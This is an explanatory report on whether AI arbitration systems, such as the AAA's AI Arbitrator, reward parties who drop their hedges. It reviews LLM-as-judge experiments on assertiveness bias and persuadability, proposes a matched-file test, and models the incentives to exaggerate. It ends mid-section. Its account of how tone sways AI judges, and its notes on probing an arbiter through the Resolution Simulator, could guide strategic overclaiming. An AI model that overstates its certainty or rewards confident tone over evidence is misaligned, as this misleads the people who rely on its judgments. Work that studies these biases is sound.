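# Incentives to overclaim certainty in disputes decided by AI arbiters

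## What overclaiming is, and where AI systems now help decide disputes

Overclaiming is stating a claim with more certainty than one has. Parties to disputes have always had some reason to do it, since a judge or arbitrator may take a firm statement for a strong case. In late 2025, arbitration bodies began to let AI systems draft decisions from the parties' written submissions. If such a system gives more weight to a flat assertion than to the same assertion with its doubts stated, overclaiming helps a party and puts at a disadvantage any party that states its doubts, whether out of honesty or because its lawyers owe the tribunal candor. No one has yet published a measurement of this effect in real AI-decided cases, and most of the argument about how parties would respond rests on theory and on experiments in other settings.

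An AI arbiter is any AI system that decides a dispute or drafts a decision that a human then approves. The systems now in service all do the latter.

### Overclaiming, lying, advocacy and overconfidence

In a hypothetical dispute, Alder, a subcontractor, claims $50,000 for delay from Birch, the contractor on a building job. Alder says Birch sent its drawings late, which left Alder's crew idle. Birch says the crew was too small to have started on time anyway. After reading their site records, Alder's managers think it about 60% likely that the drawings caused the delay. A party's credence is how likely it thinks its own claim is to be true, so Alder's credence is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

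Alder's stated certainty is how sure its words make it sound, on the same scale. "The late drawings probably caused the delay" sits somewhere around 0.6 or 0.7, and "The late drawings caused the delay" sits near 1. The word "probably" is a hedge, as is "to the best of our knowledge": wording that lowers stated certainty. If Alder files the flat sentence it overclaims by about 0.4. It does so even if the drawings did in fact cause the delay, because the comparison runs between the sentence and Alder's belief and leaves the truth of the matter out. (The numbers are rougher than they look. No dictionary fixes the probability that "probably" conveys, and two readers may well take it differently.)

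Lying is asserting what one believes to be false. Alder thinks its claim is more likely true than not, so the flat sentence is not a lie. Writing "we are certain that the drawings caused the delay" would be a lie, because that sentence describes Alder's own state of mind and Alder knows it is not certain. A party with a credence of 0.2 in the claim that files the flat sentence both lies and overclaims.

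Overclaiming is harder to distinguish from ordinary advocacy. An advocate making the best case for Alder puts the delivery log on the first page and leaves Birch to bring up the size of the crew. Neither choice tells the reader how sure Alder is. Experienced readers of briefs also know that lawyers state claims without qualification by convention, and they discount those claims. To them, "the late drawings caused the delay" means something closer to "this is our case", and its stated certainty is well below 1. Whether an unqualified sentence in a brief overclaims therefore depends partly on who is reading it, so it matters a good deal whether an AI arbiter applies the discount that an experienced arbitrator would.

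Overclaiming differs from sincere overconfidence. Suppose Alder's managers are 95% sure, and say so, but such claims by people in their position prove true only 60% of the time. The managers are badly calibrated, meaning their stated certainties do not match how often their claims prove true, but they do not overclaim, because they report what they believe. The difference matters for remedies because a party that exaggerates for advantage may stop when the advantage goes away, whereas an overconfident party will go on writing the same brief. An arbiter that sees only the flat sentence cannot tell whether the party that wrote it was exaggerating or overconfident.

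The assertion advantage gives parties a motive to overclaim. It is the rise in a party's chance of winning when its hedges are removed and nothing else changes, and it is a property of the arbiter. Experiments with language models as judges give some reason to expect AI arbiters to have one, though the experiments did not take place in real arbitrations.

### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The best-documented AI arbiter belongs to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit that administers arbitrations, private proceedings in which the parties accept an arbitrator's decision in place of a court's. The AAA and its international division, the ICDR, opened the service on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

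The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (version effective February 18, 2026) require both sides to opt in. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, and the respondent has ten business days to accept. If the respondent refuses and the parties have already agreed to AAA arbitration, the case moves to the traditional procedure. By opting in, both sides consent to have the AI system make "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews and finalizes. The claimant then has ten business days to file a written statement with exhibits and legal authority, the respondent has ten more to answer, and the claimant has another ten to reply. The AI system and the human arbitrator may consider only what those submissions contain.

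Next the system summarizes each side's claims, evidence and law, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them. According to the service's own web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the system then summarizes the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, generates an analysis of each issue on which the arbitrator can give feedback, and drafts an award. The parties see none of this work, only the award once the human arbitrator has issued it.

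That arbitrator, whom the AI system selects from the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) national roster, may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The AAA requires the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback, barring exceptional circumstances. Afterwards, the arbitrator can fix clerical and calculation errors but cannot revisit the decision.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. It trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards (arbitrators' written decisions), refined it with expert-labeled examples, and gave it a structured library of legal prompts, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two arbitration lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), put the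 number at about 1,400 cases, all of which went forward without witnesses. The AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* adds that the models work from defined collections of text and that the system uses retrieval, in which software fetches relevant passages before the model writes.

The awards are the part relevant to overclaiming. Omer Er, a New York lawyer, warned in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* that such a collection carries the biases of past decisions. If the arbitrators who wrote those awards favored the firmer brief, a system that learned from their reasoning could do the same. Whether they did is an open question.

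By late 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) had expanded the service to cover two-party, documents-only commercial cases as well as construction cases. It is less clear how large a claim can be. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reported a $25,000 limit in May, but the AAA's February rules state none.

Very little information is available on actual cases. As of March 2026 the system had issued no awards, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. No later count had been found by December. For comparison, parties filed 580,000 cases of all kinds with the American Arbitration Association in 2025.

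The American Arbitration Association (AAA) publishes savings figures for its AI arbitrator of 20–25% in time and 35% or more in cost, which its web page now attributes to "early results". These figures cannot have come from decided cases originally, because the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated October 13, 2025, gave the same ones three weeks before the service opened and attributed them to early testing. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports a larger time saving projected by the AAA, with awards in 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, a reduction of 40 to 50%.

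Speed and cost don't show how the system responds to wording. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* video on guardrails and oversight mentions evaluations for reliability and potential bias. Results from these would be far more useful here, but none have surfaced.

### Two related systems

On August 4, 2026, ADR Chambers (2026), a dispute resolution firm in Toronto, launched aiADR, a service for disputes over small sums. The AI system identifies the issues, makes findings of law and fact, and reaches a decision based on the parties' material and arguments. A human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound. Parties pay a fixed fee, and the firm promises a result in under two months. The human's role looks narrower than at the AAA, where the arbitrator may rewrite the entire draft, but this description comes from a press release, which is weak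 evidence of what reviewers do in practice.

The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026), which takes one party's submissions and returns a simulated, non-binding decision using the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. The AAA presents it as an aid to planning and settlement, but a party could also run its brief through the simulator with and without its hedges and compare the two decisions. There is no report of anyone doing so, and a simulation based on only one side's papers would be an imperfect guide to a contested case.

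### Whether the problem can arise in such a scheme

There is a serious argument that overclaiming can do little or nothing to sway the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. One would most expect confidence to pass for truth in live testimony, and the AAA's scheme has none. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) notes that limiting the scheme to documents excludes every case that depends on witness testimony or credibility. Asked whether the system suited complex or subjective cases, the AAA answered "Not yet". In a small construction claim, the contract, the schedule and the dated delivery notes may settle the matter however confident the parties sound.

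Besides, a human arbitrator signs the final award and, according to the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, is responsible for it. The AI's draft cites the record, so the arbitrator can find and strike out bold statements that no exhibit supports.

This is persuasive when the documents resolve the case, but less so when they do not, and delay claims tend to produce such cases. A delivery note can show that the drawings arrived nine days late, but not whether the crew would otherwise have started on time, how many of the lost days were due to the drawings rather than the weather, or what an idle day cost. Those questions all depend on what would have happened if the drawings had been on time, which the parties have to describe in words. One party may write that the drawings delayed it by nine days. Another, with the same records, may write that it estimates six to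 nine days and cannot rule out other causes. Excluding witnesses does not remove this difference, and it takes away an ordinary remedy, a hearing at which an arbitrator could ask whoever wrote the first statement how sure they are.

The parties' check on the AI summaries does not obviously help. It protects a party from a summary that misstates its case to its disadvantage. But if Alder files a qualified claim and the summary omits the qualification, Alder is the party best placed to notice and has little reason to complain. The AAA's rules do require parties to behave honestly, and the AAA may decline to administer the case further if they don't, but how much doubt this requires them to state is a question about duties of candor.

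Er argues in Mealey's International Arbitration Report that the human arbitrator's job changes from deciding the case afresh to assessing reasoning that a machine has produced. Someone reading a draft for mistakes will catch a wrong date or an invented precedent. But a draft that preferred Alder's account because Alder wrote more firmly may contain no such mistake, and on a balanced record it would look like an ordinary weighing of the evidence. Human review is a real check, but it is weakest against this kind of influence. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises a similar problem in its report on an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI, which is how anyone could detect such overreliance without glaring signs such as hallucinations.

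Bates and Torres-Fowler caution in Law360 against expecting too much of the AAA's tool, which they say does not "rewrite parties' incentives". This also means that parties keep whatever reason they had to overstate their case before a human arbitrator. An AI arbiter could strengthen or weaken that reason, depending on how it treats hedged claims.

### The numbers for Alder and Birch

All the numbers for Alder and Birch are assumptions, used to illustrate the consequences. The arbiter awards the whole $50,000 or nothing. The evidence is evenly balanced, so if both sides hedge, each wins half the time. Each side is 60% sure that it is right. They cannot both be right, and their probabilities add up to more than 100%, so there is a little sincere overconfidence in the case before anyone overclaims.

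If only one side drops its hedges, that side wins 60% of the time instead of 50%, an assertion advantage of 10 percentage points. (This 60% is a chance of winning and is unrelated to the 60% that each side believes.) The sum in dispute is twice the limit that the National Law Review reported for the AAA's service, so the case should not be taken as typical of those the service handles. The 10 points were not measured on that service or any other. A real arbiter's figure could be larger, or zero, or negative if the arbiter distrusts unsupported flat claims.

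## Testing whether an AI arbiter rewards unhedged claims

Anyone with access to an AI arbiter could measure its assertion advantage. So far, researchers have run similar experiments on large language models (LLMs) that grade other models' answers, a use that developers call "LLM-as-a-judge". In pointwise judging, the model assesses each answer on its own against the evidence or a standard. In comparative judging, it chooses between two answers. How much a hedge counts against an answer seems to depend a good deal on which format the researchers used.

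### Experiments on short answers

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) started with 320 factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They phrased every answer in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), once flatly and once with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably", which gave 5,120 items. The judge, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), was given a correct reference answer with each question.

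When the model judged answers one at a time, it accepted nearly all the correct ones, whether they were unhedged (99.84%) or hedged (99.92%). But when it compared two correct answers, it chose the unhedged one 1,276 times out of 1,280 and declared a tie the other four times. If both answers were wrong, it usually declared a tie (1,134 ties, against 116 wins for the unhedged answer and 30 for the hedged one). An unhedged wrong answer beat a hedged correct one only twice in 1,280 comparisons. Datta and Baitalik conclude that assertiveness worked as a tie-breaker and hardly ever overrode the facts.

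Datta and Baitalik had expected a different result, because in a pilot with 80 items the model had penalized hedges even when it judged answers singly. It accepted 19 of the 20 correct flat answers but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones. When they went through the errors, they found Hindi sentences so unnatural or ambiguous that the model could plausibly have misread them. After they simplified the templates and enlarged the set, the gap disappeared, but the model still preferred flat answers in comparisons. A model's response to clumsy wording can therefore be mistaken for a penalty on hedging in general, and anyone who tests an arbiter with machine-made hedges runs the same risk.

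The pilot had seemed to confirm an earlier finding that some AI judges accept correct answers less often when they are hedged. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER and used it to test five judge models from OpenAI and Meta. When judging answers one at a time, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers without hedges but only 73.7% of the same answers with hedges added. For Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. For GPT-4-turbo, it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

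Some of this drop may have the same cause as the one in the pilot. About a quarter of EMBER's hedges are "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I cannot say for certain" or "I don't know", and a strict grader might read an answer that opens like that as a refusal. But on a sample of 100 answers, human graders graded 87.3% correctly in the plain versions and 87.0% in the hedged ones. This small sample suggests that the hedged wording was clear enough for people.

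Lee and colleagues also tested phrases that add certainty, such as "I am confident" and "undoubtedly". Most of the models rated these below a plain statement but above a hedge. If arbiters behave the same way, a party would gain by deleting "probably" but would gain nothing more by adding "certainly". Alder's most effective option would then be a plain statement, which would overclaim without being a lie.

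EMBER's comparative part, in which the judge had to pick the correct one of two outputs, seems to conflict with Datta and Baitalik's result that facts nearly always outweigh style. GPT-4o picked correctly 93.3% of the time when both outputs were in plain form and 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. Llama-3-8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The two studies used different models and hedges, but the difference more relevant to disputes is that Lee and colleagues gave the judge no reference answer in this part. A model that has to work out the right answer may use tone as a clue, which it would have little reason to do if it could look the answer up.

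Pointwise judging is not reliably safe either. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested language models as evaluators of job interviews. Every model tested scored hedged answers lower than confident ones, and the average score was about a fifth lower (2.610 against 3.276). Unlike Datta and Baitalik's factual questions, interview questions have no answer key and may lead an evaluator to think that confidence is part of what the employer wants.

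### What might carry over to disputes

An arbiter has to choose between two rival accounts without an answer key to check them against. Suppose it has read the delivery log and the site records and still can't tell whether Alder's crew would have started on time. The case is then close to a tie, and GPT-4o-mini almost always preferred the unhedged answer in ties. This preference does little harm when a model is grading two correct answers, but in Alder's case it would decide who gets the $50,000.

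A real case would probably not produce a result as lopsided as 1,276 out of 1,280. Datta and Baitalik's answers were one sentence long, and they point out that an unhedged sentence also looks more like the reference answer, so the model may have been matching formats. A party's submission is far longer, and a few hedges are a small part of it. The two answers were also both correct and agreed with each other, so the model could choose between them only by style. Alder and Birch contradict each other, and an arbiter can look for exhibits that bear on the contradiction before relying on tone. It is also unclear how far a working arbiter compares the parties' accounts with each other. The American Arbitration Association's system produces an analysis of each issue, which could involve weighing the two accounts against each other or checking each against the record.

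The models have also changed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that models which reason at length before answering were less susceptible to every bias tested, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. It did not test for a preference for unhedged answers. It is reasonable to expect some improvement there too, but this still needs to be tested.

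An AI arbiter that can check the evidence may still defer to a false assertion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that could inspect a database. The judge confirmed that a transfer had moved all 200 rows correctly, but still failed the work after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert. It gave the work a score of 0.70, while a judge that had not seen the assessment gave it 0.99. This is a single example, and it tested a claim of authority, not a firm tone.

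### Legal arguments before AI judges

Suttle and Lillis (2026) came closer to arbitration in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using opposing advocates and real legal disputes. They took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent shows that competent lawyers disagreed, so neither outcome is plainly wrong. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Suttle and Lillis then gave the facts and one argument for each side to 20 judge configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

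The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so each would have won about half the time if the judges had gone by the merits alone. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate in a pairing typically won 58% to 71% of the time, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to over 90% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis also reran the cases between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. This changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were at the low end, between 11% and 18%. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency, since the judges sometimes decided the same case differently even with no arguments. But for almost every configuration, reversing the order changed considerably more results than that inconsistency would explain.

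Neither result shows an assertion advantage, because Suttle and Lillis did not vary stated certainty. They told every advocate to make the strongest argument it could while staying honest and faithful to the facts. GPT-5.1 may have beaten GPT-4o by sounding more certain, but it may equally have found better points or ordered them better.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the effect of legal content from that of rhetorical form, but their evidence is weak. If poor advocates lose because they miss good points, a summary of the points made in the real case ought to help them. Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against itself, with only one side given the summary. That side won more often in all eight trials, taking 51% to 68% of cases, but only one result was statistically significant on its own. When every advocate had the summary, the stronger ones kept most of their lead. Content appears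 to explain some of the difference between advocates, but the experiment could not show how much.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for persuasiveness and agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. So the AI judges were responding to something that these two readers did not much care about. It may have been stated certainty, but the comparison does not settle this. Suttle and Lillis have made their data public, so someone could score the 1,200 arguments for how sure they sound and check whether the surer ones won more often. That would be easy to do, but it would show only a correlation, since a model that writes firmly may also reason better.

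### How people respond to confidence

Human arbitrators may also favor firm claims, so it would help to compare the AI system with the people whose work it takes over before blaming it for rewarding such claims.

People tend to believe confident speakers, but they revise that belief when the confidence proves misplaced. Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, ran two experiments with college students. As the British Psychological Society describes one of them, the students heard from two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to listeners caring about calibration and using confidence as a stand-in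 until they learn how well calibrated a speaker is. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found the same when they asked participants to choose between opposing witnesses. The ability to take calibration into account seems to develop with age. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated speakers, but children of five and six did not.

Some listeners distrust high confidence from the start. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people forecasts on topics such as investments and sports results. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people (those who did well on a short test that rewards checking one's first answer) tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, except where a forecaster could reasonably be sure.

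An experienced arbitrator is probably more reflective than the average participant, and has read many overstated briefs. That is some reason to expect a small assertion advantage among human arbitrators, perhaps even a negative one. But none of these studies used arbitrators, and the witnesses and forecasters in them were not parties with money at stake. It is also unknown how AI judges compare with human ones in legal disputes. Suttle (2026) says in *Judge Dread?* that finding out whether AI judges are more or less persuadable would require experiments on judges.

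The experiments with witnesses also suggest that overclaiming could backfire. If Alder states flatly that its crew was on site on Monday and a delivery note shows otherwise, a human reader may start to doubt Alder's other flat statements. None of the studies of AI judges above addresses whether an AI arbiter would do the same.

### A test with matched case files

A tester can measure the assertion advantage with pairs of case files that differ only in one party's hedges. Alder writes in one file that the late drawings "probably caused" the delay, and in the other that they "caused" it. The exhibits and everything Birch writes stay the same. Each pair should come from a different dispute with closely balanced evidence, because wording is unlikely to change the outcome when the documents settle the case. The tester should vary the respondent's hedges instead of the claimant's in half of the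 disputes, in case the arbiter treats the two roles differently.

Choosing which hedges to delete requires legal judgment. In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant has to show that its account is more likely true than not. "Probably" meets that standard, and an arbiter that marks a claim down for it is close to making an error of law. A claimant who writes "may have caused" makes a real concession, and writing "six to nine days" instead of "nine days" changes the amount of the claim. An arbiter ought to respond to concessions like these, so the main test should leave them out. Two or three lawyers who don't know the purpose of the exercise should confirm that both versions make the same claim and read naturally, which would catch the kind of fault that spoiled Datta and Baitalik's pilot. Deleting hedges also shortens a text, and some AI judges favor longer ones. The benchmark in *Toward Robust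 LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which lists assertiveness among the biases of AI judges, controls for length for this reason.

The arbiter should read every file in both orders, once with Alder's submission first and once with Birch's. It should also read some files twice with nothing changed, to show how often its decisions vary by chance. The test is worth running on several models because one model's results can't be assumed to hold for another. In EMBER, when the models judged answers singly, hedges hurt correct answers far less with GPT-4-turbo as the judge than with GPT-4o. When the models compared two answers, hedges hurt correct answers slightly more with GPT-4-turbo. An operator that replaces its model should run the test again.

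If the system works in stages, the tester should record the output of each one. A hedge could drop out of the summary before it reaches the model that drafts the decision, and the test would then show no advantage for unhedged claims even if that model would reward them. The award after human review matters more to the parties than the draft. The reviewer might remove some of the effect, although the American Arbitration Association's chief technology officer, whom Suttle quotes, describes the human's role as "to review and validate the AI's output".

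To help interpret the result, the test should also include some files in which the evidence clearly favors one side. An arbiter that guesses would also show little or no assertion advantage, but its mistakes on clear cases would reveal the guessing. GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting was the least persuadable judge in Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, but it looked steady because it was partly guessing, and it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the order was reversed. In other files, the party that writes flatly should make one checkable mistake, to test whether the arbiter then trusts it less, as the students did with the confident witness.

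The test measures how much a party gains by deleting its hedges, which a party would want to know when deciding how to write its brief. A positive result would not prove that the arbiter is irrational. If parties mostly hedge when they have doubts, a hedge is evidence about the strength of a claim, and a sensible reader gives it some weight. The hedges in the test carry no such information because the tester added them, but the arbiter has no way of knowing that.

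For the human control, experienced arbitrators should decide the same disputes from the same papers. Each arbitrator should see only one version of any dispute, because a person who read both would notice the trick. An AI system that starts afresh each time can judge both versions, which has a large effect on the cost.

### How many case files the test needs

Suppose that deleting Alder's hedges changes the winner in 20% of pairs. If those changes went equally in both directions they would cancel out. A net advantage of 10 points means that in 15% of pairs Alder wins only with the flat version, and in 5% it wins only with the hedged one. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, checks whether such an imbalance is larger than chance would produce. The number of pairs it needs is approximately

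n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² ÷ d²

where p is the share of pairs that change outcome and d is the net advantage. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from asking for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the advantage if it exists. With p = 0.20 and d = 0.10, the bracket comes to about 1.24 and n to about 155. An advantage of 3 points needs about 1,740 pairs, because the number grows roughly with the inverse square of d.

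| Net advantage | Pairs needed if 20% change outcome | Pairs needed if 50% change outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 155 | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 625 | about 1,570 |
| 3 points | about 1,740 | about 4,360 |

The 20% is an assumption. The nearest evidence is from Suttle and Lillis, where reversing the order changed 11% to 18% of results for the large commercial models and as many as 58% for the least stable one. Deleting a few hedges may well change fewer. An unstable arbiter needs a bigger test because its random changes hide any consistent ones. A tester should run a small pilot to estimate p before deciding how big the test should be.

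These figures count disputes, and extra readings of the same dispute do not replace new disputes. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials on 15 disputes, which gives strong evidence about those 15 but weaker evidence about new ones. Testing two versions of each of 155 disputes, in two orders and with three models, takes 1,860 readings. The readings should be cheap, and most of the expense would be in writing 155 realistic and evenly balanced files. Even if a test of this size found no advantage for unhedged claims, an advantage of up to about 7 points would remain possible.

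The human control needs more decisions because it compares two separate groups rather than pairs. Detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 60% takes about 390 decisions on each version, or nearly 800 in total. Showing that unhedged claims gain a larger advantage with the AI system than with human arbitrators would take even more. A tester may be able to afford only 100 decisions on each version from working arbitrators, which would be enough to reliably detect an advantage of about 20 percentage points or more.

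## What a single party gains by sounding more certain than it is

Suppose Alder must decide how certain to sound while Birch keeps hedging. If Alder drops all its hedges, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, which is worth $5,000 on average with $50,000 at stake. Overclaiming may also bring a penalty, for instance if the arbiter detects it and makes Alder pay part of Birch's costs. Alder can also drop only some of its hedges, and a short calculation shows how much hedging serves it best.

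### Alder's best statement

Let p be Alder's credence, 0.6, and m its stated certainty. S is the stake, $50,000, and b is the rise in the chance of winning for each unit of stated certainty. Going from 0.6 to 1 adds 10 percentage points, so b is 0.10 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. The expected cost of overclaiming is k(m − p)², where a larger k means a heavier cost. "Expected" means averaged over the chance of getting caught, so a 10% chance of a $10,000 sanction counts as $1,000. Compared with stating its true credence, Alder gains

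Sb(m − p) − k(m − p)²

Every extra point of stated certainty brings in the same amount, $125. The cost of an extra point starts near zero and grows as the overclaim grows. Alder should therefore keep raising its claim until the next small step costs as much as it brings in, which happens when Sb = 2k(m − p). Rearranging gives the best statement:

m = p + Sb ÷ (2k)

If the result is above 1, Alder claims full certainty, since the scale goes no higher.

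| k | Expected cost of claiming 100% | Best stated certainty | Net gain from the best statement | Net gain from claiming 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,250 | $1,000 | 100% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $15,625 | $2,500 | 100% | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $31,250 | $5,000 | 80% | $1,250 | $0 |
| $125,000 | $20,000 | 65% | about $310 | −$15,000 |

At k = $6,250 the formula gives 1.6, which is above the maximum of 1, so Alder claims full certainty. At k = $31,250 the penalty for claiming full certainty equals the gain, but Alder would still come out $1,250 ahead by stating 80% while believing 60%. A test of whether the full overclaim is profitable would miss this. A penalty that deters the full overclaim still leaves a partial one, which is harder to notice because a phrase like "very likely caused the delay" does not look like an exaggeration.

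The size of the overclaim, Sb ÷ (2k), does not depend on p. At k = $31,250, a party that believes its claim is 20% likely to be true states 40%. The overclaim grows with the stake, so if the sum in dispute doubled to $100,000 and k stayed at $31,250, Alder would claim certainty again. A fixed schedule of sanctions would therefore restrain parties more in small cases than in large ones.

Alder overclaims only partially because the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration costs almost nothing. If the cost were proportional to the exaggeration, Alder would state 60% when the charge was above $12,500 per unit and 100% when it was below. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives a reason to expect something like the squared form. If the chance of detection is fixed and penalties grow faster than the lie, the expected cost also grows faster than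 the lie. Small overclaims in a brief probably cost even less, because it would be very hard to show that a party that wrote "very likely" believed only "probably".

Imprecise language also limits what a heavy penalty can do. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender whose language does not quite fit what the sender knows. Enforcement can punish only departures from the conventional meaning of words. A higher penalty reduces exaggeration, but it also makes the sender pass on more of the error in the language itself.

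No one has estimated k for an AI-decided case. Kartik mentions three deterrents that would raise k: penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying a report, and people's dislike of lying. Alder's unqualified sentence is not a lie and requires no falsified record, and without a hearing nobody can ask its managers how sure they were. This suggests that k is small unless a party is scrupulous or its lawyers fear discipline.

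The formula also assumes that Alder cares only about average winnings and that each point of certainty helps equally. The second assumption is doubtful near the top of the scale, because most of Lee and colleagues' models marked down words like "undoubtedly". Alder's "100%" is therefore best understood as a plain sentence without hedges.

### An arbiter that expects exaggeration

In the calculation above, the arbiter responds to Alder's words the same way whatever Alder's reasons for choosing them. An arbitrator who knows that claimants exaggerate might discount their claims. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) analyze this situation in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*. In their model, a sender knows the true figure and reports a figure to a receiver who wants the truth. The sender wants the receiver to settle on a higher figure. The figures have no upper limit, which fits a claim for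 days of delay because Alder can always add another day.

In one version, the sender incurs a penalty of k times the square of the lie. It wants the receiver's estimate to be d above the truth, and its loss from missing that target is the square of the miss. The sender overstates every figure except the lowest possible one, and the overstatement approaches d ÷ k as the true figure rises. A sophisticated receiver can work out the overstatement and subtract it to recover the exact truth, so the sender incurs the penalty without deceiving anyone. The sender still can't stop exaggerating, because the receiver expects it to. If Alder lost six days and wrote "six", an arbiter that expected padding would conclude that it had lost fewer.

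In another version, lying carries no penalty, but the receiver may be credulous and take the report at face value. A sender who puts the chance of this at q overstates by d ÷ q. Suppose Alder lost six days, wants the arbiter to believe it lost eight, and thinks there is an even chance that the arbiter is credulous. It claims ten days. A sophisticated arbiter infers that the true figure is six, while a credulous one believes ten. If the chance of a credulous arbiter falls to one in four, Alder claims fourteen.

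The sender exaggerates more when credulous receivers are rarer. Its only restraint is the risk that a credulous receiver will believe more than the sender wanted, such as ten days when it wanted eight. When such receivers are rare, that risk matters little until the exaggeration is very large. Few claimants would mind an award bigger than they hoped for, so this restraint is mostly absent from disputes, and the version in which lying itself makes the sender worse off is the better guide. In both versions, the sender exaggerates even when the receiver sees through it.

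### When the top of the scale fills up

Certainty cannot exceed 100%, and Kartik studies claims on a scale that has a maximum. Each sender has to claim a little more than a sender with a slightly weaker case to set itself apart, so senders "run out" of claims before the strongest cases are reached. Senders with weaker cases still make distinct claims, which a sophisticated receiver can decode. Those above some cutoff all make the highest claim, which economists call pooling. The cutoff rises as senders lose more by lying, but no finite loss eliminates pooling. When senders lose almost nothing by lying, nearly everyone claims the maximum.

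The Alder numbers can illustrate this if we also assume that parties' credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a sophisticated arbiter knows what parties gain and lose by exaggerating. A party's chance of winning then rises by 0.25 for each unit of credence that the arbiter infers. With k at $31,250, parties with different credences below about 68% make different claims, and all parties above that cutoff claim certainty. For a party at the cutoff, claiming certainty raises the arbiter's estimate of its credence from 68% to 84%, the average among parties who claim certainty. The higher estimate is worth about $2,000 to the party, which is also what the additional exaggeration costs.

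| At k = $31,250 | Credulous arbiter | Arbiter that corrects for motive |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, which believes 60%, states | 80% | about 80% |
| The arbiter's estimate of Alder's credence | 80% | 60% |
| Alder's result, compared with a truthful claim taken as true | $1,250 better | about $1,200 worse |
| Parties that claim certainty | those at 80% or above | those at about 68% or above |
| The arbiter's reading of a claim of certainty | 100% | about 84% |

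Alder writes nearly the same thing in both columns. The correcting arbiter reads it accurately, and Alder bears the expected cost of overclaiming with nothing to show for it. But the correcting arbiter can't tell a party that is 70% sure from one that is 99% sure, because both write "certain". (It would also apply its correction to an honest party that wrote 60% and meant it.)

At k = $6,250, claiming certainty raises the arbiter's estimate of even a hopeless claim from 0 to 50%. This gains the party $6,250 and costs it $6,250, so every party can do at least as well by claiming certainty as by stating its true credence. If they all claim certainty, the arbiter can't use those claims to judge who has the stronger case.

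Correction has a drawback here, since more parties claim the highest level of certainty when the arbiter corrects for overclaiming than when it is credulous. In the model in *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006), teaching naive receivers about the sender's motives can similarly reduce the information that the sender conveys. The senders in that model face no penalty for lying and hold back only for fear that a naive receiver will believe too much, so the result can't be assumed to hold in litigation. It does suggest that making an arbiter more suspicious won't necessarily make its decisions better informed.

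Laboratory evidence supports the general pattern. In an experiment by Cai and Wang that Ottaviani and Squintani discuss, participants with a strong incentive to exaggerate sent the highest available message 57% of the time. Messages near the top carried less information than low ones, but receivers still responded more to higher messages and learned more than the theory of fully rational players predicts. Real parties may not push their claims to the top of the scale as often as the theory implies.

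### Is a language model a credulous arbiter?
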